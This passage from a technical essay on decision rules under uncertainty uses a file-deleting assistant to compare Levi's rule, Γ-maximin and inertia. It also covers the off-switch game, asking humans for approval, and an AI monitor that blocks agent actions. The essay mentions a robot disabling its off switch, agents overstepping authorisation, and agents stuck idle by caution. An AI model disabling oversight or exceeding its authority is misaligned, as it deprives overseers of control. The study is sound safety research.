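This is enough because, if such a weighting w exists, N passes the first test. Each option's expected value under w is an average of its scores. That average is 0 or less, so the option's lowest score, which is its security level, must also be 0 or less. N's security level is exactly 0, so no option beats it on the second test. If no such weighting exists, N fails the first test and Levi's rule cannot select it.

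On the menu N, A, B, N isn't E-admissible, so Levi's rule selects B and risks losing 2 points.

One more candidate can change that. Suppose an auditor may be about to inspect the drive. If so, the user wants nobody to touch it, and every action scores −1. N is now best under one candidate, so it is E-admissible. Levi's rule and the other two all select it, even if the menu includes C and D. The size of the loss and the number of candidates that favour action make no difference.

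With enough evidence against an audit, the assistant would act, but how much is enough depends on the rule. Let v be the highest probability of an audit that the assistant still permits, and suppose it also permits every division of the remaining probability between space and records. On the menu N, A, B, C, compressing the logs has a worst expected value of 2(1 − v) − v, or 2 − 3v, so the assistant leaves N under inertia and Γ-maximin if v is below 2/3. The better of A and B is worth at least (44/13)(1 − v) − v, which is positive if v is below 44/57, or about 0.77. If v is between 2/3 and 44/57, the assistant acts only under Levi's rule.

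### Randomising and splitting the drive

The disagreement on the menu N, A, B disappears if the assistant may randomise. Suppose it deletes with probability p and archives otherwise. Its expected score is 14p − 2 if the user wants space and 8 − 12p if the user wants records. Both equal 44/13, or about 3.38, at p = 5/13. Γ-maximin selects this lottery over N, and an inertia rule may also move to it. Levi's rule selects it too, because at w = 6/13 every lottery between A and B is among the best options, and this one has the highest security level.

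The match with the earlier figure of 3.38 follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which the highest expected score a lottery can guarantee equals the value of the best option at the least favourable weighting. Some lottery therefore beats N under every candidate exactly when N is not E-admissible. So once lotteries are available, all three rules lead to doing nothing under the same condition, apart from ties. For example, no lottery beats N under the audit candidate, because every action scores −1 under it.

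However, the assistant still ends up performing either A or B. If the toss comes up "delete", deleting still scores −4 if the user wants records, and the assistant has learned nothing about the user. If it then applied Γ-maximin again to N, A and B, it would do nothing. The guarantee therefore holds only if the assistant carries out the result without reconsidering. A user who wanted records and lost the old files might also reasonably object to the use of a coin toss.

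A defender of the lottery can answer that expected values already average over luck. B's score of −2 might average a likely small loss and an unlikely large one, and the assistant accepted that. But the assistant creates the lottery's uncertainty itself, and whether that matters depends on what counts as the worst case. If the assistant compares worst outcomes instead of worst expected values, the lottery has a security level of −4, and under Γ-maximin the assistant again does nothing.

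Splitting the folders in the same proportions avoids the dispute, because it scores 3.38 under both candidates without a coin toss. But this works only if scores grow in proportion to the number of folders. They don't if, for instance, a set of accounts with a third of its pages missing is as useless as no accounts.

### Why trade can stop

Economists have found the same kind of inaction in markets. *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets* (Chambers and Melkonyan, 2018) describes the standard expectation that two people with the same tastes but different holdings will trade to insure each other. If one earns more in wet years and the other in dry years, each can promise to pay the other in their own good years. Work by Bewley and by Luca Rigotti and Chris Shannon showed that inertia can prevent this trade.

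An agreement between two such people must pass every test either of them applies, so adding a person to a trade is much like adding candidates to a unanimity rule. For the same reason, there can be a range of prices at which nobody is willing to buy or sell.

These results assume that each person starts with a fixed income in each state of the world. Chambers and Melkonyan consider people who can instead choose from a convex set of incomes, meaning that any blend of two available incomes is also available. In their example, farmers decide how far to prepare for drought, and even those with identical beliefs and land may gain by betting with each other.

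Suppose two farmers can each produce any wet-year income x and dry-year income y with x² + y² = 100, and both permit probabilities of a wet year from 0.4 to 0.6. One happens to prepare mainly for drought and earns 5.55 in a wet year and 8.32 in a dry one, which is the best plan at 0.4. The other prepares mainly for rain and earns 8.32 in a wet year and 5.55 in a dry one, which is the best plan at 0.6. Neither can find a plan for their own farm that has a higher expected income at every permitted probability.

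Together, the two farmers can each end up about 0.14 better off whatever the weather. If both prepare evenly, each farm earns 7.07 in either kind of year. The first farmer then pays the second 1.39 in a wet year and receives 1.39 in a dry one.

As with the split drive, the farmers gain because a combination of the original options passes the unanimity rule, although each option failed it alone. Some of the inaction therefore comes from offering only all-or-nothing choices, which a designer can change without relaxing the rule.

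### Many candidates and many actions

With two candidates, there is often an action that both score above 0, but finding one gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Say that an action passes if all n candidates score it above 0. If each candidate does so with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the action passes with probability q = 0.9ⁿ. An inertia rule needs only one action that passes, so having several to choose from helps. With 20 independent actions, at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)²⁰.

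| Number of candidates | One action passes | At least one of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.9998 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

If each candidate approves 90% of actions, an assistant that can think of 20 different actions will almost always find one that all 10 candidates approve. With 50 candidates, it finds none and does nothing nine times out of ten. It would need about 134 independent actions to have an even chance of finding one that all 50 approve.

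Levi's rule rarely results in doing nothing (N) in the same setting. Suppose every approved action scores 1 and every other action scores −1. For N to be E-admissible, some weighting must put at least half its weight on candidates that reject each action. Under that weighting, candidates must reject an average of at least 10 of the 20 actions, so at least one candidate must reject 10 or more. The probability that any of the 50 candidates does so is less than 0.0004. The drawback is that Levi's rule nearly always selects an action that some candidates reject.

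Independence is a strong assumption, and the results change a great deal without it. If the 50 candidates are really five groups of ten, and the members of each group always agree, a given action passes with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If all 50 always agree, the probability is 0.9. Candidates that an assistant derives from the same few facts about its user will probably overlap in this way, so counting candidates can overstate the risk that the assistant ends up doing nothing.

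Opposed candidates have the reverse effect. Suppose ten candidates each reject a different tenth of all possible actions. Each approves 90% of actions, but every action has one candidate against it, so no action passes. A and B are a small example of this, because deletion is good for space for the same reason that it is bad for records.

Correlation between actions makes inaction more likely. If the 20 actions are minor variations on one plan, a candidate that rejects one rejects them all, so the other 19 add nothing. Compared with independent actions, the chance that at least one passes drops from 0.9998 to 0.35 with 10 candidates, and from 0.10 to 0.005 with 50. To avoid idling, an assistant should therefore look for actions that put different things at risk.

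### Ways out of inaction

The most direct remedy is to prune the candidates. Cutting the list from 50 to 10 raises the chance from 0.10 to 0.9998 that at least one of 20 actions passes. But an assistant that drops candidates merely because they rule out actions may drop the right one, so it needs evidence, and doing nothing may not supply any. N scores 0 under both of the original candidates, so an assistant that leaves the drive alone and then sees a score of 0 has learned nothing about which is correct, and it can keep doing nothing because it still lacks evidence.

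Another remedy is to allow actions that a few candidates reject or that risk only a small loss. If the assistant with 50 candidates lets an action pass when no more than five reject it, the chance that a given action passes rises from 0.005 to about 0.62. If the candidates are equally likely to be right, an action that passes has at most a 10% chance of being worse than N. If the assistant instead limits the size of the loss, then on the menu N, A, B, a limit of 2 points admits archiving and a limit of 4 also admits deletion. Small losses can still add up. An assistant that archives 100 drives whose users all want space loses 200 points, even though no single loss exceeds the limit.

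A cumulative budget controls the total. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, apply one to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward of the action it chose. The agent has a baseline policy, such as a company's current strategy, and must keep its total expected reward above a fixed share of the baseline's. After every round t,

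total for the agent ≥ (1 − α) × total for the baseline.

A small α allows only small losses. In each round the algorithm does the following:

1. It builds a confidence set of reward parameters that fit the data so far.
2. It finds the action with the highest possible reward under any parameter in the set.
3. It calculates the agent's total, including this action, under the worst parameter in the set.
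4. It takes the action if that total satisfies the constraint, and otherwise follows the baseline.

Suppose one user has many similar drives, N is worth 10 points per drive, and the other scores are measured from that baseline, so deletion is worth 22 or 6 and archiving 8 or 18. Let α be 0.1, and suppose the user rates each drive after the assistant has finished. Deletion has the highest possible reward, but on the first drive its worst case of 6 is below the required 9, so the assistant leaves that drive alone. It also leaves the second and third alone. On the fourth, the worst total is 10 + 10 + 10 + 6 = 36, exactly 90% of the baseline's 40, so the assistant chooses deletion.

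The assistant then learns from the rating whether the user wants space or records, and takes the better action on every later drive. In the worst case, it loses 4 points once and gains 8 on each drive from the fifth onwards. Asking the user might have provided the same information without the deletion, but the budget also works when the user doesn't answer questions and only reacts to results.

Kazerouni and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm satisfies the constraint throughout and the number of rounds it spends on the baseline stays below a limit that does not grow with the length of the run. Inaction is therefore temporary. The proof requires the baseline to earn at least a fixed positive amount each round. If N scores 0, a 10% allowance is also 0, and the assistant in the example always chooses N. The zero point of a reward function is usually arbitrary, so the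 designer has to assign N a value or set the allowance directly, for instance at 1 point per drive.

A budget is harder to manage when actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) points out that an action can look safe for one step but lead to a state from which the agent can't recover. Returning to the baseline may then not rebuild the budget, because the baseline no longer earns what it would have earned if followed from the start. If the assistant deletes records that the user needs every month, leaving the drive alone afterwards no longer earns the full 10 points.

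They also find that the obvious ways to state the constraint don't work. An agent can't guarantee that its actual rewards will keep up with the baseline's, since even the best policy can earn low rewards by chance. If the constraint instead averages over everything the learning algorithm might have done, the agent can't estimate that average well from its single history. They settle on comparing the expected reward of the sequence of policies the agent has followed with that of following the baseline from the beginning.

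Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the level of caution, λ, instead of fixing it in advance. They generalise AUP's penalty to measure how far an action's scores, under any set of scoring functions, depart from those of a baseline action. They prove that, under mild conditions, the agent always takes the baseline action once λ is high enough. After each step, the agent changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the loss it has just observed, from 0 to 1, α is the average loss it may incur in the long run, and η sets the size of the adjustment.

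With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a full loss raises λ by 0.095 and a step without loss lowers it by 0.005, so after a full loss the agent needs 19 steps without loss to become as free to act as it was before. An agent that has retreated to the baseline therefore gradually starts to act again, as long as the baseline causes no losses. The guarantee covers only losses that the agent observes. If an assistant deletes a contract and the user discovers this a year later, the assistant has already counted that step as one without loss and lowered λ.

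## Asking a human when several options remain

An assistant that deletes files and then reads the user's rating learns what the user wants only after the files are gone. Asking first can supply the same information, but it takes the user's time, and the user may answer wrongly, carelessly or not at all. Deferral to the user is therefore another option with its own scores, and the assistant needs a reason to choose it, just as it does for deletion (A) or archiving (B).

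### Three ways to ask

The assistant can put the matter to its user in three ways:

- *Ask which candidate is right.* The user says whether they want space or records, and the assistant takes the best option for that answer.
- *Hand over the decision.* The assistant lists the options and carries out the one the user picks.
- *Propose an action for approval.* The assistant asks whether it may delete the old files. If the user refuses, it does nothing.

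Let c be the number of points lost by sending one message. If the user always responds correctly, the first two ways of asking both score 12 − c when the user wants space and 8 − c when the user wants records. They differ when the assistant has overlooked a possibility, such as the auditor's visit that makes every action score −1. Then a user who can only answer "space" or "records" ends up with −1 − c, while a user who sees the whole menu can pick N and lose only c. But a user picking from the menu has to know what each option does, for instance that copying everything might fill the drive, while a user naming a goal only has to know what they want.

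A proposal is worth less. Proposing deletion scores 12 − c if the user wants space but −c if the user wants records, because the assistant does nothing after a refusal. It could do better by learning from the refusal. With only two candidates, a user who rejects deletion must want records, so the assistant could archive everything and score 8 − c, or 8 − 2c if archiving needs a second approval.

### Asking as a fifth option

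The first kind of question, Q, can be added to the menu as an option that scores 12 − c if the user wants space and 8 − c otherwise. If w is the probability that the user wants space, Q's expected score is 8 + 4w − c. Q is at least as good as A when w is at most 1 − c/12, and at least as good as B when w is at least c/14. Some w satisfies both conditions when c is at most 84/13, or about 6.46.

Up to that cost, Q is E-admissible. Its security level is then at least 1.54, compared with −2 for B and −4 for A, so Levi's rule selects it. The other rules have different limits:

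| Rule | Menu N, A, B, C, Q | Without C |
|---|---|---|
| Levi's rule | Q if c is below 6.46, otherwise B | Q if c is below 6.46, otherwise B |
| Γ-maximin | Q if c is below 6, otherwise C | Q if c is below 8, otherwise N |
| Inertia, starting at N | Q if c is below 6, Q or C from 6 to 8, then C | Q if c is below 8, otherwise N |
| Inertia, starting at A | A | A |

The last row shows a serious defect in the inertia rule. An assistant that has already scheduled the deletion never asks about it, however small c is. If the user wants space, the assistant will delete the files whether or not it asks, and asking loses c, so asking doesn't beat A under both candidates. An assistant that starts at B never asks either.

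Levi's rule has the same abrupt cut-off that excluded C. At c = 7, asking would score at least 1, but the rule selects archiving everything, which could score −2. Asking is also less attractive when a good compromise is available. If the options include D, which scores 5 whatever the user wants, Levi's rule selects asking only when c is below 4.2, and Γ-maximin only when c is below 3.

Suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability e and the assistant follows it. Q then scores 12 − 14e − c if the user wants space and 8 − 12e − c if the user wants records. The second score is always lower, so it is the security level. On the original menu, Q is E-admissible only if c is at most 6.46 × (1 − 2e). An error rate of 25% halves this limit to 3.23. At 50%, the answer is no better than a coin toss and the limit is zero.

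### The off-switch game

Proposals have received the most theoretical attention, mainly because switching a machine off is a way of refusing what it is about to do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to maximise value for a human, but which doesn't know the value U of an action it could take. The robot can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

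Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

If the human allows exactly the actions that have positive value, Δ is never negative. The human removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones, so waiting can't reduce the expected value. If the robot thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible, Δ is positive.

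For deletion on the shared drive, Δ is the smaller of 12w and 4(1 − w). At w = 0.5, acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 6, so Δ is 2. Δ is highest, at 3, when w = 0.25, and falls to 0 when the assistant is certain either way, so the assistant has a reason to defer only when it is uncertain about the user's wishes.

Human error weakens that reason. If the user responds wrongly with probability e, waiting at w = 0.5 is worth 6 − 8e, so the assistant should act without approval once e exceeds 0.25. At w = 0.9, waiting is worth 10.8 − 11.2e and acting is worth 10.4, so even a 4% error rate makes acting better. An assistant that is completely certain should wait only for a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

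They also derive a formula for a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(the human overrules the robot's best guess).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with the action's value, so the first term multiplies the robot's uncertainty by the human's responsiveness to that value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

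A designer should not make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that underrates its own evidence chooses poor actions to propose. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. The robot's incentive to leave the switch working also depends on the human's response being its only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

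### A human with several values

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add a learning stage to this game. The human first compares pairs of options, and the robot uses the comparisons to estimate the human's utility function. It then recommends a new option in place of the status quo. It can carry out the recommendation, keep the status quo or let the human decide between them. For a human with a single utility function, they prove four results:

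| | Robot has no uncertainty | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human who makes errors | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the errors and the uncertainty |

When sending messages reduces utility, the tie in the first cell disappears, and a robot that is certain never defers, even to a rational human. An uncertain robot defers to a rational human only if the expected improvement is at least as large as the utility lost by sending messages.

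Benavoli and colleagues tested the effect of representing uncertainty in 1,000 simulations. In each, they generated a random utility function, produced 30 noisy comparisons from it and had four versions of the robot choose an action. The version that kept only a best estimate of the utility function never deferred. The other three represented uncertainty with varying accuracy but made similar decisions, which suggests that a rough measure of uncertainty is much better than none. However, the simulated humans made exactly the kind of errors the robots assumed, so the simulations illustrate the theorem and don't show how real people would respond.

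The model also covers what to propose. One strategy recommends the option with the highest expected benefit, and another recommends the option the human is most likely to accept. Benavoli and colleagues call the second strategy "corporate" because it generates many messages over repeated interactions. At w = 0.5 on the shared drive, the first strategy proposes deletion, which is worth 6 on average after allowing for refusals. The second proposes compressing the logs, which is worth only 2 but would always be accepted. An assistant can therefore have a high approval rate because it passes over more valuable options that the user might refuse.

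So far the user has wanted one thing and the assistant has not known which. Users can also care about both space and records without having a fixed way to trade them off. Suppose such a user chooses between A and B by applying whatever weight on space feels right that day. If the weight varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, it is above 6/13 about 78% of the time, so the user picks deletion in about 78% of comparisons and archiving in the rest, although their values haven't changed. The same user always picks C over N, because C is better for both space and records.

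Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational human who answers this way looks to the robot like a human with one utility function who makes errors. The apparent errors are largest where the values conflict most. By the earlier results, a robot without uncertainty would never defer to this human. The comparisons that developers use to train language models usually have this flaw, since annotators have to choose one of two answers and can't call them incomparable.

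If the human may report that options are incomparable, each option has a list of utilities instead of a single one. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, in this case, deferring to a rational human is "never dominated", whether or not the robot is uncertain. This doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer, because it may choose another undominated option.

Suppose the assistant recommends deleting files to a user who values both space and records. In the model, a user keeps the status quo, N, unless they find the new option better. Deferring to this user therefore leads to N, which scores 0 and 0, while deleting the files without asking scores 12 and −4. Neither is better on both scores, so both are undominated. Benavoli and colleagues accept that in such cases the robot remains undecided and takes no action.

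The assistant needs another rule before it will defer. A worst-case test would exclude deletion but leave deferral tied with doing nothing (N), and any penalty for sending a message would break the tie in favour of N. The assistant has nothing to gain from asking this user to approve the deletion because it already knows the answer.

Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge Garber and colleagues' objection that the guarantees fail if the human and the robot have different beliefs about the world. For example, the user may pick archiving because they think the drive has plenty of room, when the assistant knows it is nearly full. The assistant should tell the user about the shortage before asking them to choose.

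### Learning from a mentor

A single question settles a single choice. An agent that works for years needs a policy for when to ask, and ideally it asks less as it learns. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that combines a worst-case rule with a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world, each of which predicts both observations and rewards, and to many models of how the mentor behaves. At each step it decides as follows:

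1. It keeps the most probable world-models until their probabilities add up to more than a set level β, such as 0.95.
2. It finds the plan with the highest worst-case value across those models. Call this value Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates X, the value of following that mentor in that world.
4. It draws a positive random number Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own plan.

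The theory requires rewards between 0 and 1. Adding 8 to each score on the shared drive and dividing by 20 gives 1 or 0.2 for deletion, 0.3 or 0.8 for archiving, and 0.5 either way for compression. In this example, the agent cares only about the immediate reward, considers space and records equally likely, and expects the mentor to be equally likely to delete or archive. Both candidates stay in the set, so compression is the plan with the best worst case, and Y is 0.5.

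The agent can defer only if it draws a mentor who suits the world it has drawn. If Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers 25% of the time when it draws a mentor who deletes and a user who wants space, and 15% of the time when it draws a mentor who archives and a user who wants records. Each combination comes up a quarter of the time, so the agent defers in 10% of cases and compresses the logs in the rest. For a one-off choice, this is far too rarely if asking is little trouble. Deferring this rarely makes more sense over a long series of steps, where a small chance of asking at each step is enough for the agent to learn from its mentor.

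Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's and may be worth more. The probability that it defers approaches 0. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before, such as the loss of a user's only copy of a file, even if its designers never described the event. (The mentor may still cause it.)

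The proof relies on the agent having, for any event in a broad class, a model that matches reality until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can distinguish this model from the truth before the event, so it stays in the set if β is high enough. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent takes another plan, or defers to its mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of 0, whereas a plain worst-case rule might have it do nothing.

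These guarantees assume that the true world is among the agent's models. They also describe what happens eventually, with no limit on how long it takes. Cohen and Hutter offer no practical way to run a powerful version of the agent.

Most learning algorithms with guarantees rely on trying every kind of behaviour, which is dangerous if some errors are permanent. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns to similar situations. They prove that, under standard assumptions, both the number of questions it asks and its regret (the total reward it loses over all steps compared with a reference policy) grow more slowly than the number of steps.

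Both the share of steps on which the agent asks a question and the average loss per step therefore shrink towards zero. If questions grew with the square root of the number of drives, for example, an assistant would ask 10 times over 100 drives and 100 times over 10,000, so the rate would fall from 10% to 1%. Plaut and colleagues believe theirs may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment with no second chances. The proof assumes that similar situations call for similar actions. A user whose drives look alike but serve different purposes would have to answer more questions.

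### When a question is worth its cost

A simpler rule, asking whenever two or more options remain admissible, leads to unnecessary questions because two options can both be E-admissible even when the choice between them matters little. Suppose an assistant sorts 100 folders and loses 2 points for each question it asks. For 90 of the folders, a wrong choice loses at most 1 point, and for the other 10 it loses 12 or more. Asking about every folder loses 200 points. Asking about only the 10 important ones loses at most 110, with 20 for the questions and up to 90 for errors on the rest.

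Under the same policy, the assistant also fails to ask some questions that it should. If it knows that w is between 0.5 and 1, only deletion is E-admissible among the original four options, so it deletes the files without asking. But w may be 0.5, which means an even chance that the user wants records. Deletion is then worth 4 and asking is worth 10 − c, so asking is better whenever c is below 6.

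The alternative is to ask only when the possible regret exceeds the penalty for asking, c. If the test uses the largest regret, the assistant asks too often. Deletion's largest regret is 12, so under this test an assistant that would otherwise delete the logs should ask even at c = 11. Asking then scores 1 or −3, depending on what the user wants, while compressing the logs scores 2 either way.

Expected regret avoids this problem. At weight w, the better of A and B falls short of a correct answer obtained without a penalty for asking by the smaller of 12(1 − w) and 14w. This gap peaks at 6.46, the same limit as before, when w = 6/13. Treating Q as an ordinary option therefore already means asking only if that penalty is no more than the expected regret at some permitted weight.

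The recommendation is firmer when the range of weights is narrower. If w is between 0.3 and 0.7, the expected regret is at least 3.6. If the cost of asking is below 3.6, asking is the only E-admissible option, so the assistant doesn't need a second criterion. Between 3.6 and 6.46, other options are E-admissible too, but asking has the highest security level. Above 6.46, the assistant should choose without asking.

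### Questions and approvals in practice

The best measurements of how people and software divide these decisions come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on its coding agent, Claude Code, using data mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

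In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, when the agent stopped on its own, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to get approval or confirmation in 11%. In most other cases, it needed something before it could continue, such as test results or a password.

These figures suggest that the agent asks more when it has more reason to be unsure, but they don't show that it asks at the right moments. Anthropic notes that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features may affect the rate. The company also used its own model to classify the data and, for privacy reasons, could not inspect the underlying conversations.

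Users review fewer actions in advance as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. They also interrupt more often, with interruptions rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. Stepping in works when an error is easy to reverse, but is less useful against a deletion that takes a second and can't be undone.

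Users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warns of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The programmer Simon Willison also doubts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps leads to safe behaviour.

The 93% figure doesn't measure how many prompts users read. If 7% of the proposals were bad, perfectly careful users would accept 93%. If 10% were bad, users who accepted 93% must have accepted at least 3 of every 10 bad ones.

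Inattention does more harm with some kinds of question than with others. Approval prompts are risky because a user who clicks without thinking lets the action go ahead. Suppose the user reads a message with probability r and otherwise clicks the first button. A proposal to delete then has a security level of −4(1 − r) − c. When r = 0, this is lower than the security level of deleting without asking, because c, the penalty for sending the message, is also subtracted. If the assistant instead asks whether the user wants space or records and shows the answers in random order, a careless click is equally likely to pick either answer, and the security level is 8 − 6(1 − r) − c. At r = 0.5 and c = 1, the security level is −3 for the proposal and 4 for the question.

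Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with a mode in which a second model decides whether to block an action. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the shared drive, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent started to delete the copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. The second model would block that deletion. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, the agent has to stop and ask the user. Users receive fewer questions this way, which should make careful answers more likely, but some actions they should have been asked about will go ahead.

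### When the human can't choose or doesn't answer

A user may read the question carefully and still have no answer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people's preferences may be incomplete because they can hold values with no common measure. They also argue that people often construct preferences from their reasons and values instead of recalling preferences they already have. A user who needs space for a project and also feels responsible for the records may find A and B as incomparable as the assistant does.

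This case differs from that of a user who can't tell two options apart because they are nearly equal in value. Benavoli and colleagues also model that user and find that a robot with no uncertainty shouldn't defer when the difference is too small for the human to notice. The robot can make that choice itself because little is at stake, whereas choosing between A and B could disappoint the user badly.

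The answer "I can't choose" rules out the idea that only one of the two candidates matters, which gives the assistant a reason to look for options that serve both, such as D or a way of dividing the folders. If no such option exists, the assistant can hand over the decision. The user then has to choose without theory to settle the matter, but it is their own drive and they can take responsibility for the choice. The assistant shouldn't treat that choice as evidence of a settled preference, which is the mistake Benavoli and colleagues describe.

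Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that guidance can also come from the standards appropriate to an assistant's role. People could agree, for instance, that an assistant never destroys records unless the owner has clearly asked it to. This standard would rule out A without anyone having to decide whether space matters more than records. It works as a default, but one that people have chosen for a reason.

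If the user doesn't reply at all, the assistant needs a fallback. Let q be the probability of silence, and suppose it doesn't depend on what the user wants. The table shows the value of asking with each possible fallback:

| If the user doesn't reply | User wants space | User wants records | Security level at q = 0.5, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 12 − 12q − c | 8 − 8q − c | 3 |
| A: delete old files | 12 − c | 8 − 12q − c | 1 |
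| B: copy all to an archive | 12 − 14q − c | 8 − c | 4 |
| C: compress logs | 12 − 10q − c | 8 − 6q − c | 4 |

If the assistant tells the user it will delete the files tonight unless it hears otherwise, that corresponds to the second row, which has the lowest security level. Archiving is the safest fallback if the user replies more than half the time, and compression is safer if replies are less frequent. Doing nothing is never the safest of the four fallbacks, because compression is better whatever the user wants, but it may be the only one a designer can trust across many tasks. Claude Code's automatic mode ends the process when it reaches its limit of blocked actions and has no interface for asking a human.

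## How choices shift with the menu, the candidates and their scales

An assistant's menu depends on which options it happened to think of. Its list of candidates depends on which wishes it considered, and the scales depend on how somebody assigned the numbers. A rule whose choices change with these details is hard to rely on, even for a single decision.

If the only options on the shared drive are archiving everything (B) and compressing the logs (C), an assistant following Levi's rule compresses the logs. B is best when the weight w is below 0.6 and C when it is above, so both are E-admissible, and C has the better worst case (2 against −2). If deletion (A) becomes available, C is no longer best at any weight, and the assistant archives everything. Adding an option that the assistant doesn't choose therefore changes its choice from C to B.

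### An option the assistant never picks

Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, describes a diner who orders chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, then switches to steak when the waiter explains that there is no more fish. This switch breaks a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called property α: if a rule picks an option from a menu, it must also pick that option from any smaller menu that contains it.

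| Menu | E-admissible options | Levi's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | B |
| A, C | A, C | C |
| B, C | B, C | C |
| A, B, C | A, B | B |

C wins both of its pairings but loses when A and B are both present.

Any rule that scores each option independently of the others and picks the highest satisfies property α, because removing a lower-scoring option doesn't change the highest score. Γ-maximin on the whole menu is such a rule, with security levels as the scores, and so is maximizing expected value at a fixed w. An inertia rule also satisfies α as long as the status quo stays the same, because it decides whether a move is allowed by comparing only two options.

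Under minimax regret and breadth of support, removing an option that was not chosen can change the choice. Suppose C guarantees 3.5 points, which makes it E-admissible alongside A and B. Its largest regret is then 8.5, against 12 for A and 14 for B, so minimax regret picks C. Without B, the best available score if the user wants records falls from 8 to 3.5. A's largest regret drops to 7.5 while C's stays at 8.5, so minimax regret now picks A. Breadth of support picks A from A, B and D, but picks D from A and D alone, because D is then best over 0.56 of the range.

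### Whether unresolved conflict excuses the switch

Bradley asks which consistency conditions still make sense for an agent with a set of probabilities, and drops one that Sen called β. Under β, if two options are both acceptable and a new option rules out one of them, it must also rule out the other. An improved deletion that scores 13 and −3 rules out the original deletion, but it does not rule out archiving. Bradley argues that β suits only an agent that judges its options on a single scale.

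Bradley keeps property α and also property γ, which requires that an option acceptable on each of two menus stay acceptable when the menus are combined. E-admissibility satisfies α but breaks γ, since doing nothing is E-admissible against A alone and against B alone, but not when both are available. Maximality satisfies both properties. Levi's rule fails both, and Bradley considers it worse than E-admissibility alone. He prefers maximality for ruling out options, but it leaves too many, and he finds no fully satisfactory rule for choosing among those that remain.

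The economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti defend breaking property α in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007). They describe an arbitrator choosing between three ways to divide something, X, Y and Z. The arbitrator first removes any division if another would leave someone better off and nobody worse off, then picks the fairest of the rest. Suppose the arbitrator would remove X because of Z, X is fairer than Y, and Y is fairer than Z. Given all three, the arbitrator removes X and picks Y, but given only X and Y, the arbitrator picks X. This breaks property α, but the procedure seems reasonable because the arbitrator applies the same two tests in the same order every time.

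Levi's rule also applies two tests in a fixed order, but Manzini and Mariotti prove that no sequence of tests like the arbitrator's can reproduce its choices on the shared drive. Each of the arbitrator's tests compares options two at a time. If C wins against A and against B, the first test that separates C from either one must favour C. Neither A nor B can then remove C when all three are present, however many tests there are. Levi's rule does remove C, because A and B jointly exclude it.

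*Categorize Then Choose* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) allows this kind of joint exclusion in a second model, where one group of options can eliminate another. It also discusses a closely related model by Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni, which has the same structure as Levi's rule. The agent ranks the options in several ways, keeps only those that come first in at least one ranking, and applies a single preference to choose among them. On the shared drive, each value of w supplies a ranking and the security level supplies the preference.

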